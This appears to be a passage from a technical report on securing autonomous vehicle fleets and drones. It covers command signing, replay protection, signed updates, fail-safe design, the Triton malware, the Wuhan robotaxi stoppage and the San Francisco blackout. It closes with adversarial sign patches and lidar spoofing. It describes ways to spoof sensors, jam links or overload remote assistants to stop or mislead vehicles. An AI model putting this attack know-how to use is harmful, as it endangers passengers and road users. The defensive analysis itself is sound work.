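Before sending the order, the server runs it and the key through a mathematical function. The result is a short string called a message authentication code, which the server attaches to the order. The car repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If someone has changed "depot" to "harbor" along the way, the codes differ and the car discards the order.

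A digital signature does the same job with a pair of keys. The server signs with a private key, and the cars check the signature with a public key that cannot produce signatures. An attacker therefore cannot use anything stored in a captured car to forge commands, but signatures are longer and take more computing.

Neither method prevents replay. An attacker might record a genuine stop order and resend it days later during rush hour, when its code would still be correct. The server can prevent this by numbering its orders, so that the car rejects any number it has already seen. But an attacker could block an order and deliver it an hour later, when its number would still be new to the car. A timestamp lets the car detect the delay, provided its clock agrees with the server's. Vehicles often set their clocks by satellite, and attackers can spoof satellite signals, so a careful design uses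 both a number and a timestamp.

Finally, the car checks whether the sender is allowed to give this order. A remote assistant with a genuine login should be able to suggest a path but not install software. Kia's web systems failed at this step.

### Drones and army vehicles

Many drones exchange commands with their ground stations in an open message format called MAVLink. Its first version had no protection against forged commands. MAVLink 2 added signing, which appends 13 bytes to each message: one to identify the link, six for a timestamp and six for an authentication code. Six bytes allow about 281 trillion codes, so an attacker trying 1,000 random codes a second would need about 8,900 years on average to guess the right one. The drone also rejects a message unless its timestamp is later than that of the last message from the same sender on the same link.

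Signing is optional, so it protects only operators who turn it on. Anyone with the secret key can send any command, and an operator who installs the same key on every drone could lose control of all of them if one is captured.

Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro (2025), in *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs*, address this in NC2S, a design from Portugal's Military Academy and a Lisbon research institute. They criticize MAVLink for lacking authentication, which is true only when signing is off. Each NC2S message *m* has this form:

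*m* = (type, payload, *T*, HMAC_*K*(type ‖ payload ‖ *T*))

The type is one byte that identifies the kind of message, the payload is the command, and *T* is the time it was sent. HMAC is a standard way to compute an authentication code, here from these three parts joined together and the secret key *K*. The vehicle discards duplicates and any message whose timestamp falls outside a 400 ms window.

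The window has to allow for the link's latency. May Mobility's worst-case latency is 500 ms, so its vehicles would sometimes discard genuine orders under this rule.

NC2S keeps identity separate from permission. An offline authority issues certificates that prove who each participant is. The mission commander then signs a credential for each connection that lists the two parties, the permitted operations and an expiry time. The commander can transfer a drone between ground stations by revoking or changing a credential.

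| | MAVLink 2 signing | NC2S |
|---|---|---|
| Key | One secret shared by drone and ground station | A new key for each connection and direction |
| Authentication code | 6 bytes | 16 bytes |
| Replay | Timestamp must be later than the last one | No duplicates, and nothing outside a 400 ms window |
| Who may give which order | Anyone with the key may give any order | Signed credential lists the permitted orders |
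| Encryption | None | Left to the radio or network |

If an enemy captures a ground station, the station's credentials remain valid until they expire or the vehicle receives notice that they have been revoked. Jamming can delay that notice, so short expiry times are safer. But a vehicle whose credentials expire while it is out of contact may be unable to accept commands from anyone.

Rebolo and colleagues tested a prototype over Wi-Fi and over military radios. The radios kept a stable connection with few lost messages, but their latency was about 100 times that of Wi-Fi. The researchers consider the radios suitable for links between commanders and ground stations, but prefer Wi-Fi or 5G for controlling the vehicles.

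### Checking the machine and the timing

All of these methods need keys that stay secret even if someone steals the vehicle. In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets*, Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026) equipped a small wheeled robot with a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that stores keys and is designed not to release them. Before the robot joins the network, the chip proves its identity and the system checks that the robot's software is unaltered, a procedure called attestation. This added 314 ms to the start-up time, which hardly matters for a vehicle that starts a few times a day. However, the software is checked only at start-up, so the system can miss an attacker who breaks in later.

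Gonzales and colleagues also looked for attackers who sit between the controller and the robot and replace its commands. The controller sent 50 commands a second, and it shifted the timing of each one by a small random amount drawn from a bell curve. An attacker who intercepts and rewrites the commands disturbs this pattern. The robot measures the disturbance with kurtosis, a statistic that describes how many extreme values a set of numbers contains:

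*K* = [(1/*N*) Σ (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)⁴] / [(1/*N*) Σ (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)²]²

Here *d*ᵢ is the gap before message *i*, *d̄* is the average gap, and *N* is the number of messages, in this case 250. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The system raises an alarm if the kurtosis falls below 2 or rises above 4.5. In the tests, this check exposed all the injected commands, while ordinary measurements of irregular timing did not.

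The result comes from one robot on one Wi-Fi network. The method checks whether the timing follows a bell curve, not whether it matches a secret sequence, so an attacker who sent false commands with bell-curve timing might pass. An intruder on the controller would produce the right timing automatically. The random shifts have a standard deviation of 20 ms, as long as the normal gap between messages, so about one shift in six would require the controller to send a message before the previous one. It takes five seconds for 250 messages to arrive, and a car at 30 mph travels 67 meters in that time. The method could supplement an authentication code, but it is a poor replacement for one.

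The same experiments show that authenticating commands does not keep the link open. One attack forced the robot off the Wi-Fi network, and the robot immediately left its planned path. Another flooded it with traffic, which raised the share of lost messages from at most 0.08% to as much as 1.6% and made the robot turn late and wide. The robot was steered over the link, as a remotely driven car is, so a robotaxi that steers itself would be less sensitive to such attacks.

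### Signed updates

A software update needs stronger protection than a single signature, because a server that signs updates automatically must keep its key online, where an intruder might reach it. Uptane, an open framework for vehicle updates that US researchers introduced in 2016, solves this by dividing the signing between two repositories.

The image repository holds all the approved software, which engineers sign with keys kept offline. The director repository is online, records what each vehicle has installed and signs a list of what that vehicle should install next. The vehicle accepts a file only if the descriptions of it in both repositories match. An intruder who takes over the director can therefore withhold updates or choose an unsuitable mixture of genuine ones, but cannot introduce new code without the offline keys.

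Uptane also uses version numbers to stop an attacker from reinstalling an old release with a known flaw, and expiry dates so that a vehicle can detect when someone is withholding newer releases. The most important files can require signatures from several people. Some small control units lack the computing power for all these checks, so they verify only the director's signature and rely on a more capable unit in the vehicle to do the rest.

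UN Regulation 156 requires secure updating for vehicle approval in many of the countries that apply Regulation 155. The manufacturer must have a certified management system for updates, protect their authenticity and integrity, and record which software versions affect a vehicle's approval. If an update fails, the vehicle must return to its previous software version or enter a safe state. The regulation does not prescribe Uptane or any other design for meeting these requirements.

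A valid signature proves where software came from, but not that it is harmless. In 2020, the US software company SolarWinds discovered that intruders had added malicious code to one of its products before the company signed it. About 18,000 customers downloaded the infected versions. Uptane would not have helped, because the signatures were genuine.

A large enough quantum computer, or a new mathematical method, could also let an attacker forge the kinds of signature in common use today. Newer US "post-quantum" standards are designed to resist quantum computers, but replacing the old algorithms everywhere takes years. Most phones will be gone before a slow changeover ends, but a bus or truck may run for 15 years, and the key that verifies its start-up software often sits in memory that nobody can rewrite. If that key's algorithm fails, an attacker might forge software for vehicles already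 on the road, and the operator would have to replace chips instead of sending a patch. Operators can prepare by listing the algorithms in each vehicle and making sure the vehicle can accept a new one while the old one is still strong enough to protect the changeover. Drones have the further problem that post-quantum signatures can be too large for their messages. ML-DSA, one of the new standards, produces signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common current type, and a whole message in the drone protocol MAVLink 2 has at most 280.

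### Limits that survive a stolen login

An intruder who takes over the dispatch server can use its keys, so forged orders pass every cryptographic check. The operator therefore needs limits that apply even when the sender appears genuine.

An operator can require several people to approve a command. The earlier scoring example required a second employee to approve any fleet-wide stop, and cryptography can enforce that rule. For example, the operator can split the signing key among five managers so that any three of them, but no fewer, can produce a valid signature. No single computer ever needs to hold the whole key.

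This works only if the managers can see what they are approving. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign large transfers. The thieves had altered the web interface, so the signers saw a routine transaction and approved a different one. A fleet operator could reduce this risk by showing each order on a separate device that doesn't depend on the dispatch server.

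Another limit is a cap on how many vehicles can receive a certain order each minute. If the fleet has *N* vehicles, the cap is *r* vehicles a minute, and staff need *t* minutes to detect and block an intruder, the intruder can affect *N* or *r* × *t* vehicles, whichever is smaller. With a cap of 10 a minute and a 15-minute response, an intruder can stop 150 vehicles in a fleet of 1,000. Without a cap, all 1,000 would probably stop within seconds. Faster detection helps as much as a lower cap. If staff block the intruder after five minutes, the number falls to 50.

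The cap on stop orders has to be enforced outside the dispatch server, because an intruder who takes over the server could disable any cap enforced there. A separate machine could hold the signing key and refuse to sign more than 10 stop orders a minute. It should count orders from all accounts together, or an intruder with five stolen logins could stop 50 vehicles a minute.

For updates, the equivalent is a staged release. The operator might send new software to 10 cars on the first day, 100 cars for the next three days and then the rest. This catches a release that fails quickly but is much less reliable for rare problems. If a fault appears once in 1,000 car-days of driving, the first stage has a 1% chance of revealing it, and the second, with 300 car-days, about 26%. Encounters with school buses are uncommon enough that a staged release could miss a flaw in how the cars handle them, and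 malicious software can be designed to stay inactive until the release is complete.

### When the whole fleet really must stop

All of these limits also slow down the operator. If engineers discover a dangerous flaw in the driving software, they may want all 1,000 cars off the road immediately. The cap that contains an intruder determines how long that takes:

| Cap on stop orders | Vehicles an intruder can stop in 15 minutes | Time for the operator to stop all 1,000 |
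|---|---|---|
| 2 a minute | 30 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 10 a minute | 150 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 50 a minute | 750 | 20 minutes |
| None | 1,000 | Seconds |

With a cap of 10 a minute, the average car would keep driving for 50 minutes after the decision to stop it, and the whole fleet would drive for about 833 hours with the flaw. If the flaw causes one crash in every 1,000 hours, the delay causes 0.8 crashes on average. If two managers can lift the cap in three minutes, the fleet drives for only 50 hours and the expected number of crashes falls to 0.05. Approval by several people and a cap therefore work better together than either does alone, as long as enough managers are on call overnight.

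A cap of 10 orders a minute would be too low for California's geofencing rule, because directing 1,000 cars within two minutes to avoid an area means sending 500 orders a minute. The operator could instead limit the size of the area. An order to avoid a few blocks would go out at once, while one that covered half the city would need a second approval. The approver would have to be available within the two minutes.

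An operator can also make its fastest order a mild one. "Finish the trip and take no new passengers" does far less damage than "stop now" if an intruder sends it to every car, so the operator could send it without a cap. This order would be enough for many faults, such as a billing failure or a map error in a district the cars can avoid, but not for a flaw in the braking software, because finishing the trip would itself be dangerous.

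## Fail-safe actuators and what a vehicle does when the link is lost

Signatures, approvals and caps control the orders that reach a vehicle, but the vehicle also needs a rule for what to do when orders stop arriving. Industrial engineers have long used such rules and built many of them into hardware.

### Springs, relays and a second controller

Compressed air can hold the heated tank's shut-off valve open by pushing a piston against a strong spring. A small electric valve keeps the air in, but only while it has current. If the power fails, the hose splits or someone cuts the signal wire, the air escapes and the spring closes the shut-off valve, which stops the steam. The designer has to choose which position is safe for each valve, since a steam valve should close on failure but one that supplies cooling water to a hot reactor should usually open.

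A relay applies the same idea to electricity. Current in a coil makes a magnet that holds two contacts together. When the current stops, a spring pulls the contacts apart and the motor they supply loses power. An emergency stop button interrupts that current, so a broken wire has the same effect as pressing the button. The drawback is that any loose wire stops the machine. Engineers sometimes reverse the arrangement when a false alarm would be dangerous, as in a system that puts out fires by flooding a room with suffocating gas. A cut wire then leaves the room unprotected, so the equipment has to check the wire continuously.

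The tank's independent shut-off system is a small example of a safety instrumented system. The international standard IEC 61511 grades such systems by how often they may fail when they are required to act. The lowest grade allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100, and the third grade allows between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

Designers often reach the higher grades by voting among redundant sensors. A system might have three thermometers and shut off the steam when any two read too high. If each thermometer independently misses one dangerous reading in 100, at least two of them miss the same one about three times in 10,000. Voting also prevents one faulty thermometer from stopping the plant.

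The spring in a fail-safe actuator acts only after the current stops, and in a modern safety system a computer controls when that happens. Software can therefore still keep the current on when it should cut it off.

### Triton

In 2017, attackers targeted Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They moved through the company's networks to a computer that engineers used to program the controllers, and from there they installed malware that researchers named Triton or Trisis. Each controller had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming during normal operation, but staff had left it in the programming position.

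The attack failed because of a mistake. A Triconex controller runs three processors and compares their results, and in August 2017 some of the controllers detected a fault, went into their safe state and shut down the process. The investigation that followed uncovered the malware, which the security company FireEye described publicly that December. The US government later linked the attack to a Russian state research institute, and in 2022 prosecutors unsealed charges against one of the institute's employees.

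FireEye thought the attackers wanted more than a shutdown, which they could have caused far more easily. They could have quietly disabled the safety system that protected the plant against an explosion, and then disturbed the process separately.

The three processors protected the plant against a processor failure and, by luck, against badly written malware. They offered little protection against well-written malware, because one engineering computer could program all three. The key switch would have been more useful, because nobody can turn it remotely.

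### Brakes, steering and rotors

The closest vehicle equivalent to the spring-return valve is the spring brake on a heavy truck. Springs apply the brakes unless compressed air holds them back. If a leak drains enough air, the springs stop the truck without help from a driver or a computer. A trailer's brakes also come on if it breaks loose and its air hose tears.

These springs respond only to a loss of air pressure. When the command link is lost, it is safer to let the truck's software choose how to stop and leave the springs for failures of the air supply. If an electric valve released the air whenever the link went silent, anyone who could jam the link could apply the spring brakes of a loaded truck on a highway.

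Most passenger cars use hydraulic brakes, which don't apply themselves when the power fails. A human can still press the pedal, but an empty robotaxi has nobody to do so, so it needs a second way of applying the brakes, with its own power supply. Steering has no safe resting position, because wheels that straighten in a bend or stay turned after it take the car off the road. The car must be able to keep steering after a failure, so builders duplicate the motors, controllers and power supplies. Waymo's published safety material also describes a second computer that brings the car to a safe stop if the main one fails.

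This equipment is fail-operational, but unlike a spring, it depends on software. Two steering controllers that run the same software have the same flaws, and a malicious update can disable both.

A drone has no brakes to apply. When it loses its link, it usually chooses among three responses:

| Response | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | Battery and a reliable position | The battery runs down; an airplane-type drone has to circle instead |
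| Land where it is | Clear ground below | It comes down on a road, on water or on people |
| Return to its starting point | Battery, navigation and a clear route | It hits an obstacle, or false satellite signals lead it elsewhere |

An attacker who knows a drone's lost-link setting can predict what it will do when the link is jammed. If the drone is set to return and the attacker can also spoof its satellite navigation, the attacker may be able to influence where it comes down. If a hundred delivery drones lose contact at the same time and all fly back to one depot, they will arrive faster than its landing pads can take them. Before take-off, operators can give each drone a different height and a choice of landing sites, so that it needs no instructions once the link is lost.

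Legged robots have a similar problem. Cutting power to their motors makes them fall over, so they have to sit down first.

### A clock on the link

A vehicle detects a lost link with a watchdog timer like the tank's. The back end resets the timer by sending a short message, perhaps 20 times a second.

Only messages that pass the authenticity and replay checks should reset the clock that detects a lost link. Otherwise an attacker could block the real orders and replay old messages to keep the clock from running out. The regular message should come from the program that the vehicle depends on. If a separate networking program sends it, the vehicle may keep receiving it after the server's dispatch software has frozen.

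For a vehicle that needs the link in order to drive, as in remote driving, the timeout determines how far it travels without control. Let *v* be its speed, *τ* the timeout, *t* the time between the timeout and the start of braking, and *a* the braking rate. In the worst case the link fails just after a message arrives. The vehicle then covers *vτ* before the clock runs out and another *vt* before the brakes take hold. Braking from speed *v* at a constant rate takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/2*a*. The total is:

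*d* = *v*(*τ* + *t*) + *v*²/2*a*

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a timeout of 0.5 s, a reaction time of 0.2 s and braking at 4 m/s², a vehicle that loses its link travels 10.5 m before braking and 28.1 m while braking, or about 39 m in total. At 10 mph, the limit Tesla sets for its remote operators, it would stop in less than 6 m under the same assumptions, so limiting speed is a very effective protection against a lost link.

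A shorter timeout reduces the distance but causes more false stops, because mobile connections drop out briefly all the time. As an illustration, take 1,000 remotely driven vehicles that each have one interruption an hour, with an average length of half a second. If the lengths follow an exponential distribution, a share e^(−*τ*/0.5) of the interruptions outlasts the timeout:

| Timeout | Distance before stopping from 15 m/s | False stops per hour in the fleet |
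|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 33 m | 819 |
| 0.5 s | 39 m | 368 |
| 1 s | 46 m | 135 |
| 2 s | 61 m | 18 |
| 5 s | 106 m | 0.05 |

Tunnels cause long interruptions to the link, and one failed mast can cut off every vehicle nearby, so false stops come in clusters. A short timeout also makes jamming easier, because a burst of less than a second is enough to stop a vehicle at a spot the attacker has chosen. With a long timeout, the attacker has to jam for longer, but the vehicle travels farther with nobody driving.

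Responding in steps slightly improves the trade-off between stopping quickly and avoiding unnecessary stops. The vehicle could slow gently, at 1 m/s², after half a second without a signal and brake fully only after two seconds. It would then stop within about 55 m instead of 61 m, and most short interruptions would slow it slightly rather than halt it in traffic.

A robotaxi that steers itself can take the next bend without the link, so its timeout can be minutes long. It also has time to look for a place to park, though Baidu's cars in Wuhan apparently didn't do so.

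### The stoppage in Wuhan

Wuhan police began receiving calls about stationary robotaxis at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, put the number of stopped cars at about 80 to 100, slightly below the police figure, and said they were on main roads, including the city's second and third ring roads. Caixin gives a Wuhan fleet of more than 1,000 as of late 2024, so most of the cars may not have stopped in traffic. Nobody has explained whether the others were parked, connected to different servers or left out of the count.

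Lu Guanggu was riding in a Baidu robotaxi on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road when it stopped abruptly. Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that the trip should have taken about 20 minutes but took nearly two hours. Calls to customer service went unanswered, and the app still showed the trip as active. After about half an hour, the car played a recording that gave the cause as a "network issue." Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was moving fast.

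Among other passengers, one used the emergency button to reach an employee in about fifteen seconds and walked away from the car, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another pressed the button repeatedly, but the system hung up each time. That passenger called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, and the rescue staff still took a long time to come, as ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported.

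Police said nobody was injured. Videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the robotaxis from behind, and the ifeng commentary reports several such collisions. According to the commentary, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" response that stopped them where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a driving software failure.

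The passengers' accounts mostly fit that explanation. Lu's car moved off the main carriageway once the emergency system responded, so it could still drive. Some passengers could call for help from their cars, so the mobile network had not failed completely. The most likely place for the fault is therefore the back end or the connection to it. However, one passenger's screen showed a fault in the driving system itself, which is evidence against this explanation. A bad software update could also have stopped many cars at once.

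The official finding would settle this, but it had not appeared by early September. Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April it was investigating and would publish the results. FintecDaily reported on 5 September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

After the failure, Baidu suspended its whole Wuhan service on 1 April. By the end of the month, the national authorities had responded by halting new robotaxi licenses and barring companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* on 23 July that authorizations had resumed. In early August, passengers could again book Baidu's cars in three Wuhan districts, mostly on suburban roads away from the crowded center. In Caidian, one of the three districts,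 the app accepted orders, but users waited a long time without getting a car.

Nothing suggests that anyone attacked the fleet. But if cars stop in their lanes whenever they lose contact, an attacker could stop them without a password by flooding the servers with traffic or disabling a cloud service they depend on. Signature checks, a second manager's approval and a cap of 10 stop orders a minute wouldn't help, because the attacker sends no command. A radio jammer could stop cars on a few streets, but a failed back end can stop them wherever the fleet operates.

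### The blackout in San Francisco

Waymo's trouble in San Francisco three months earlier had a different cause, since its cars could still reach the back end. On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of the city and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that they have interpreted the scene correctly. The company had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages.

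Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But their requests for confirmation spiked and created a backlog, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. Waymo then paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It has not published how many requests it received or how long the longest wait was.

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at a time, who can clear about 210 requests a minute at 20 seconds each. If 500 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by about 290 a minute, leaving about 870 cars waiting after three minutes.

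The queue of cars waiting for help grows more slowly as it gets longer, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. If 1,000 cars are in the affected area, and each drives for two minutes before it meets another dark signal and asks for help, they start by sending 500 requests a minute. As more cars stop, the number of requests falls until it matches the 210 a minute that the assistants can answer. This happens when 420 cars are moving, each sending a request every two minutes. The other 580 are standing in the street, where they wait an average of about two minutes and 46 seconds per request.

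When assistants are near the limit of what they can handle, small changes in how often cars request help have large effects. If each car requested help only every four minutes, about 160 would be stopped at any moment. If each requested help every five minutes, the assistants could keep up, and only about 60 would be stopped, nearly all of them with an assistant already looking at the scene. To keep up with 500 requests a minute, the company would need 167 assistants, or 70 who each took 8.4 seconds per request.

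The model leaves out how the waiting cars affect one another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law scholar who specializes in automated driving, noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers the second car in a line achieves nothing until somebody frees the first. Smith suspected that companies' systems for sorting and assigning requests might make delays worse than the staff shortage alone would. Waymo later confirmed the backlog, which supports part of that suspicion, but its explanation didn't cover how the company orders the queue.

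An attacker could try to cause the same overload without entering any of Waymo's systems, by confusing many cars at once with tampered traffic lights or false obstacles on busy roads. An attacker could also wait for a real blackout and make it worse, or reduce the number of people answering requests. If half the assistants can't log in because an identity service is down, the limit drops from 210 requests a minute to 105, and a rate that the company handles every day might then be too much.

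Waymo's main remedy was to send its cars information about local power failures so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. The cars then make fewer requests, which is better than hiring for a yearly peak. But they also act on a message from the back end with less human checking, so the company has to protect that message as carefully as any other order.

### Whether a stopped car is safe

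Stopping has several advantages. A stationary car cannot run into anyone. If engineers don't know what is wrong with a vehicle, they can't be sure it will drive safely to the next exit, but they can be fairly sure its brakes will hold. Other drivers also know how to deal with a stopped car, because ordinary cars break down too.

Drivers cope less well with a stopped car when they are traveling fast. A driver at 80 km/h who needs 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² covers about 75 m before stopping. Behind a curve or in the dark, the driver may not be able to see that far. The passengers in the stopped car must choose between sitting in the path of traffic and walking through it, as Lu had to on the elevated road.

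The balance changes further when many cars stop together. One stopped robotaxi narrows a road for perhaps half an hour. Twenty recovery crews that each need 15 minutes per car can clear 80 cars an hour. They would need an hour and a quarter to clear 100 stopped cars and more than 12 hours to clear 1,000, even if they could get through the traffic that the cars were blocking. An ambulance may not be able to get through that traffic. Stopping can therefore be a bad rule for the fleet even when a safety analysis of one car at a time correctly shows that it is the best response to a fault.

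Engineers therefore prefer a series of responses, which go from mild to drastic as the vehicle loses more of its abilities:

| Response | What must still work | A suitable occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the trip, then park | All driving functions | Short loss of the link |
| Leave the fast road and park at the next good place | All driving functions | Long loss of the link |
| Pull onto the shoulder | Steering, brakes, sensors to the side | Failure of an important sensor |
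| Stop in the lane with warning lights on | Brakes and some power | Failure of steering or most sensors |
| Brake hard at once | Brakes | Imminent collision |

Milder responses need more working equipment, which is the reason for fail-operational design. If a car has only one steering system and one computer, a single fault leaves only the responses in the last two rows, but a car with backups can usually reach the shoulder. The main computer can also keep planning a short path to a safe stopping place and storing it in the backup, so that if the main computer fails, the backup only has to follow the last path it received.

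Losing the link damages none of the equipment in the middle column. A self-driving car that has lost contact with its servers still has its cameras, brakes and steering, so that loss alone is a poor reason to stop in a lane. Operators could test their design by identifying the most drastic response that someone can force on the whole fleet through the network without controlling a vehicle's software. If that response is anything worse than parking, the fallback is a vulnerability.

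A car that loses the link should keep driving only for a limited time, because nobody can warn it about a flooded underpass or recall it for a newly found flaw. If it could drive indefinitely without contact, an attacker could keep it on the road by jamming the link to block a genuine stop order. A time limit handles both problems reasonably well. At an average of 30 km/h, a car covers 5 km in ten minutes, which is enough to reach a parking place in most cities. The car needs a list of parking places stored on board beforehand, and cars should leave the road at slightly different times so that too many don't need the same curb space at once.

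Pulling over also has risks. It may require a lane change through dense traffic, and elevated roads often have no shoulder. A car with damaged sensors may do better to stay in its lane and slow down. So stopping in the lane has to remain available as a last resort.

It is disputed whether such a stop counts as a minimal risk condition. Smith has argued for four years that SAE J3016, the industry's main vocabulary for automated driving, should set a minimum for what the term covers. In that vocabulary, a Level 4 vehicle handles its own failures, while a Level 3 vehicle may rely on a person to take over. Smith thinks a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for help, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in Level 3. Drafters at the United Nations have changed part of their text from "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition," according to GlobalAutoRegs,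 which tracks vehicle regulations. "Mitigated" implies a smaller reduction in risk than "minimal" and is probably more accurate for a car stopped on a ring road.

### What the rules require

China issued GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a recommended standard from 2024. Sun Hang, who helped draft the new standard, explained its fallback requirement in Xinhua's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (2026). A Level 3 system should aim to stop the vehicle at the side of the road without obstructing traffic. A Level 4 system should aim to bring it to a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic, which Sun describes as the stricter requirement.

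According to the ifeng commentary, the version sent for approval in June also required the driving system to find a reasonable response using its own on-board equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and did not let it pass the problem to a remote person. TechNode confirms that the final text, now public, covers remote assistance.

On those terms, the cars that stood on Wuhan's ring roads fell well short. But the rule may be hard to enforce in less obvious cases. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), a law firm's analysis of an earlier draft, found that the draft used many undefined words, such as "appropriate" and "reasonable". The draft also gave Level 4 vehicles much briefer requirements than Level 3 vehicles, although Level 4 vehicles have nobody at the wheel. The authorities must approve each model before sale, so much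 will depend on how strictly they interpret those words. Sidley worked from a machine translation, so the wording quoted here may not be exact.

Shanghai's measures for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026, require the company to send staff to an immobilized driverless vehicle within 15 minutes, according to the guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). That deadline is sensible for one car, but if 100 cars stopped at once in different places, the company would need close to 100 crews already on duty.

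An international rule on approving automated driving systems may follow soon. The United Nations (2026) received a draft, Regulation No. 185, in July 2026. It will be adopted unless objections block it within six months of the official notice, so the outcome should be known in early 2027.

California regulates the link mainly through the company's own safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles are acceptably safe. For driverless vehicles, the California DMV's new regulations require the company to describe what triggers a request for remote assistance, how quickly staff respond, and the average and maximum latency. The company must also describe how it tested that its operations remain sound despite those delays. A test that delays one message would not reveal the problem that occurred in San Francisco, where the delay came from requests waiting for staff and not from the network.

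The definitions give the company considerable freedom in deciding how its vehicles respond to a complete loss of contact. A vehicle falls back to a minimal risk condition after a failure that keeps it from driving reliably, or when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. A car that drives itself can lose the link without meeting either criterion, unless the company has declared that its cars are designed to operate only while connected. California's definition of a minimal risk condition also includes no requirement about where the car has to be. A company could claim that a car stopped in the middle lane meets the definition, and the department would have to argue that such a stop does not reduce the risk of a crash.

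## Perception attacks on a single vehicle

A vehicle's fallback begins when its software detects a failure or a situation it cannot handle. In a perception attack, the software receives a scene that looks ordinary but is wrong. The vehicle may then drive on without detecting any failure, or stop for something that isn't there. The attacker needs only something the sensors will pick up, such as a printed pattern, a laser pulse, a radio signal or a sound, and does not need a password or network connection.

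Many false measurements never change how a vehicle moves. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) draws on 121 papers about cars, ground robots and drones to trace how such errors pass through a vehicle's software. A false object that appears in only one frame (a single camera picture or lidar scan) usually has no effect, because the tracking software corrects brief errors. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, smooths each object's path before predicting where it will go, and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving.

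### Cameras and altered signs

Camera software finds objects with a neural network, a program that has learned from labeled pictures which patterns belong to which object. Some of these patterns mean nothing to people, so an attacker can calculate a patch that makes the network miss a stop sign, report one that doesn't exist, or mistake one object for another.

The attacker needs a surface that the camera will see, such as a sign or poster, and usually a neural network similar to the vehicle's to test the pattern on. A projector can also display the pattern on a road or wall, and it leaves no trace once switched off. Some drones measure their own drift with a downward-facing camera, and light projected onto the ground can mislead them, especially indoors or at low altitude. The main obstacle is that the attacker prepares the pattern in advance, but the vehicle's view of it changes with distance,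 angle and light.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial car's sign recognition. Later papers reported high success rates, but mostly against academic software. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether three of these attacks work on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024.

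The researchers drove each car at 5 mph past stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs on the roof of a parking structure. They couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they calculated the patches against two academic networks and hoped the effect would carry over to the cars. They tried 30 combinations of car, sign and patch three times each. Two combinations worked every time, both hiding a stop sign from the same car, and the other 28 failed every time, for a success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6% against networks that the attacker couldn't inspect.

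Memory may be part of the explanation. Three of the four cars stored a sign in memory after detecting it for one second. They still had it in memory a minute after the researchers hid it, and cleared it only after passing the spot where it had been. A patch that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the camera might recognize the sign, while a false sign has to work only once. Suppose either attack has an independent 50% chance of working at each of five such moments. The patch would hide the sign throughout the approach with a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%, while the false sign would be recognized at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

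Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for this memory. The success rates of some attacks fell from about 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the network completely.

But memory can't explain all the results, because the one car without it resisted every patch, and the car that missed the stop sign had it. The low speed may also have helped the cars, since a camera captures more images of a sign at 5 mph than at 40. A robotaxi's map may also already contain the stop sign, in which case hiding it from the camera has less effect.

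### False and missing laser echoes

Lidar fires laser pulses in many directions and times their echoes. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so the echo from a van 20 m away returns after about 133 nanoseconds. If an attacker's pulse reaches the sensor after 67 nanoseconds, the sensor records a point at 10 m. The attacker needs a laser within sight of the sensor and has to keep it aimed at that small, moving target.

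Early experiments produced false points at chosen distances, even closer to the lidar than the attacker's laser. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) made Apollo's detection network report a vehicle that wasn't there. The network did not at first detect a vehicle from the few points they could inject, so they calculated arrangements of points that it would detect as one. This raised the success rate to about 75%. In a simulation, a false vehicle just ahead made the car brake from 43 km/h to a stop within a second.

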